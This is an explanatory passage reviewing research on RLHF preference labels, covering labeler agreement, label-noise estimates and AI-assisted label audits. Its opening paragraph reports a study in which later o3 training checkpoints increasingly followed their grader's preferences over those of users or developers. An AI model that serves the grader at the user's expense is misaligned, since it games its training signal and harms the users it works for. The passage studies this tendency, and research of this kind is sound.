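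A more recent paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), tested whether models follow their grader's preferences when these conflict with those of users or developers. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained each version on invented documents stating that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted the opposite. The documents described a conflict because a model that adopts a coding style it believes the grader likes may just assume that the user likes it too. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. The experiment concerns graders in general, which are often automatic, and does not show that a model learned to exploit human labelers. It does suggest that longer training can make a model give more weight to the judge's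 standard than to the user's, which would make any error in that standard more harmful.

### Rechecking the original labels

Stiennon's and Bai's teams released their comparisons, so later researchers could study the labels. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the Reddit comparisons that more than one labeler had judged. In one, about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places, 22 labelers split 11 to 11, while in another, about a relationship with a married man, all 22 chose the same summary.

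Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons chosen by how much labelers had agreed on them. They then measured how well the models' scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation.

| Comparisons used for training | Factual consistency with the article | Relevance of the content |
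|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| A balanced range | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on a balanced range of easy and hard comparisons was the best at predicting labelers' choices on new Reddit comparisons, which fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that uncertain labels were worth keeping. But it was among the worst at recognizing summaries that were faithful to the article, so a reward model can get better at predicting labelers without getting better at judging accuracy. The model trained on a random sample, which also mixed easy and hard comparisons, did well on both measures. The balanced model's low faithfulness score of 0.35 may therefore be partly due to chance in which comparisons the researchers picked.

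*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately reversed some of the labels in four datasets and found that the predictions of reward models trained on Anthropic's data became uncertain sooner than those of most of the others. It suggested that Anthropic's labels were noisier to begin with. It also found that the two replies in Anthropic's pairs were much more alike, which supports the idea that its labelers simply had harder choices to make.

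Estimates of the noise vary widely. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on all of the labels disagreed with 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of those for the Reddit summaries. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in Anthropic's data at 39%. That estimate uses a sample size of 321,600, about twice the number of comparisons Anthropic reported, so it may count the two replies in each pair separately.

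The 25% is hard to interpret as an error rate. Anthropic's largest reward model predicted about 72% of labelers' choices, so any similar model will disagree with roughly a quarter of them, whoever is right. If most labelers share a bias, the model will learn it and disagree with the labels of the few who don't. *RLTHF* reported that reversing the labels the reward model disagreed with produced better models on balance, which suggests that the reward model was right more often than not. But reversing them also makes the data more consistent, and consistent data is easier to learn from even if it is biased.

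Manual checks suggest that a human label is not necessarily wrong when a model disagrees with it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of cases in which AI models disagreed with human annotators about the structure of arguments. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 disagreements with o3-mini and 13 of 31 with GPT-4o, so reversing every disputed label would have made those datasets worse. The researchers also warned that nobody had checked for errors in the cases where the models and annotators agreed.

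Quality control does not remove such errors either. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), people recorded whether research papers included certain kinds of data, and others checked their work. An AI-assisted review of 100 entries then found that 26 were still wrong, often because people had overlooked small details.

People also notice different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one person marked 176 errors and another marked 154 in the same texts, but their marks overlapped by only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, or 0.34 by a more lenient measure. GPT-4o marked 258 errors and overlapped with the first person even less. A single annotator's list of errors, whether a person's or a model's, is therefore a poor reference standard.

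The most recent audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), used several AI models to check labels in Anthropic's test data. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18.4% of randomly chosen labels to be wrong, and 31.5% of those the audit's method had flagged as suspicious. It confirmed 191 errors in all. When the researchers added Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Any two models agreed on 60–68% of the comparisons, and they disagreed mostly because some were stricter about calling a label wrong. Anthropic's own researchers and labelers agreed at a similar rate, 63%, although the models were answering a different question. The models' verdicts are also opinions about which reply was better, so even the 38 unanimous cases show a disputed preference rather than a proven error.
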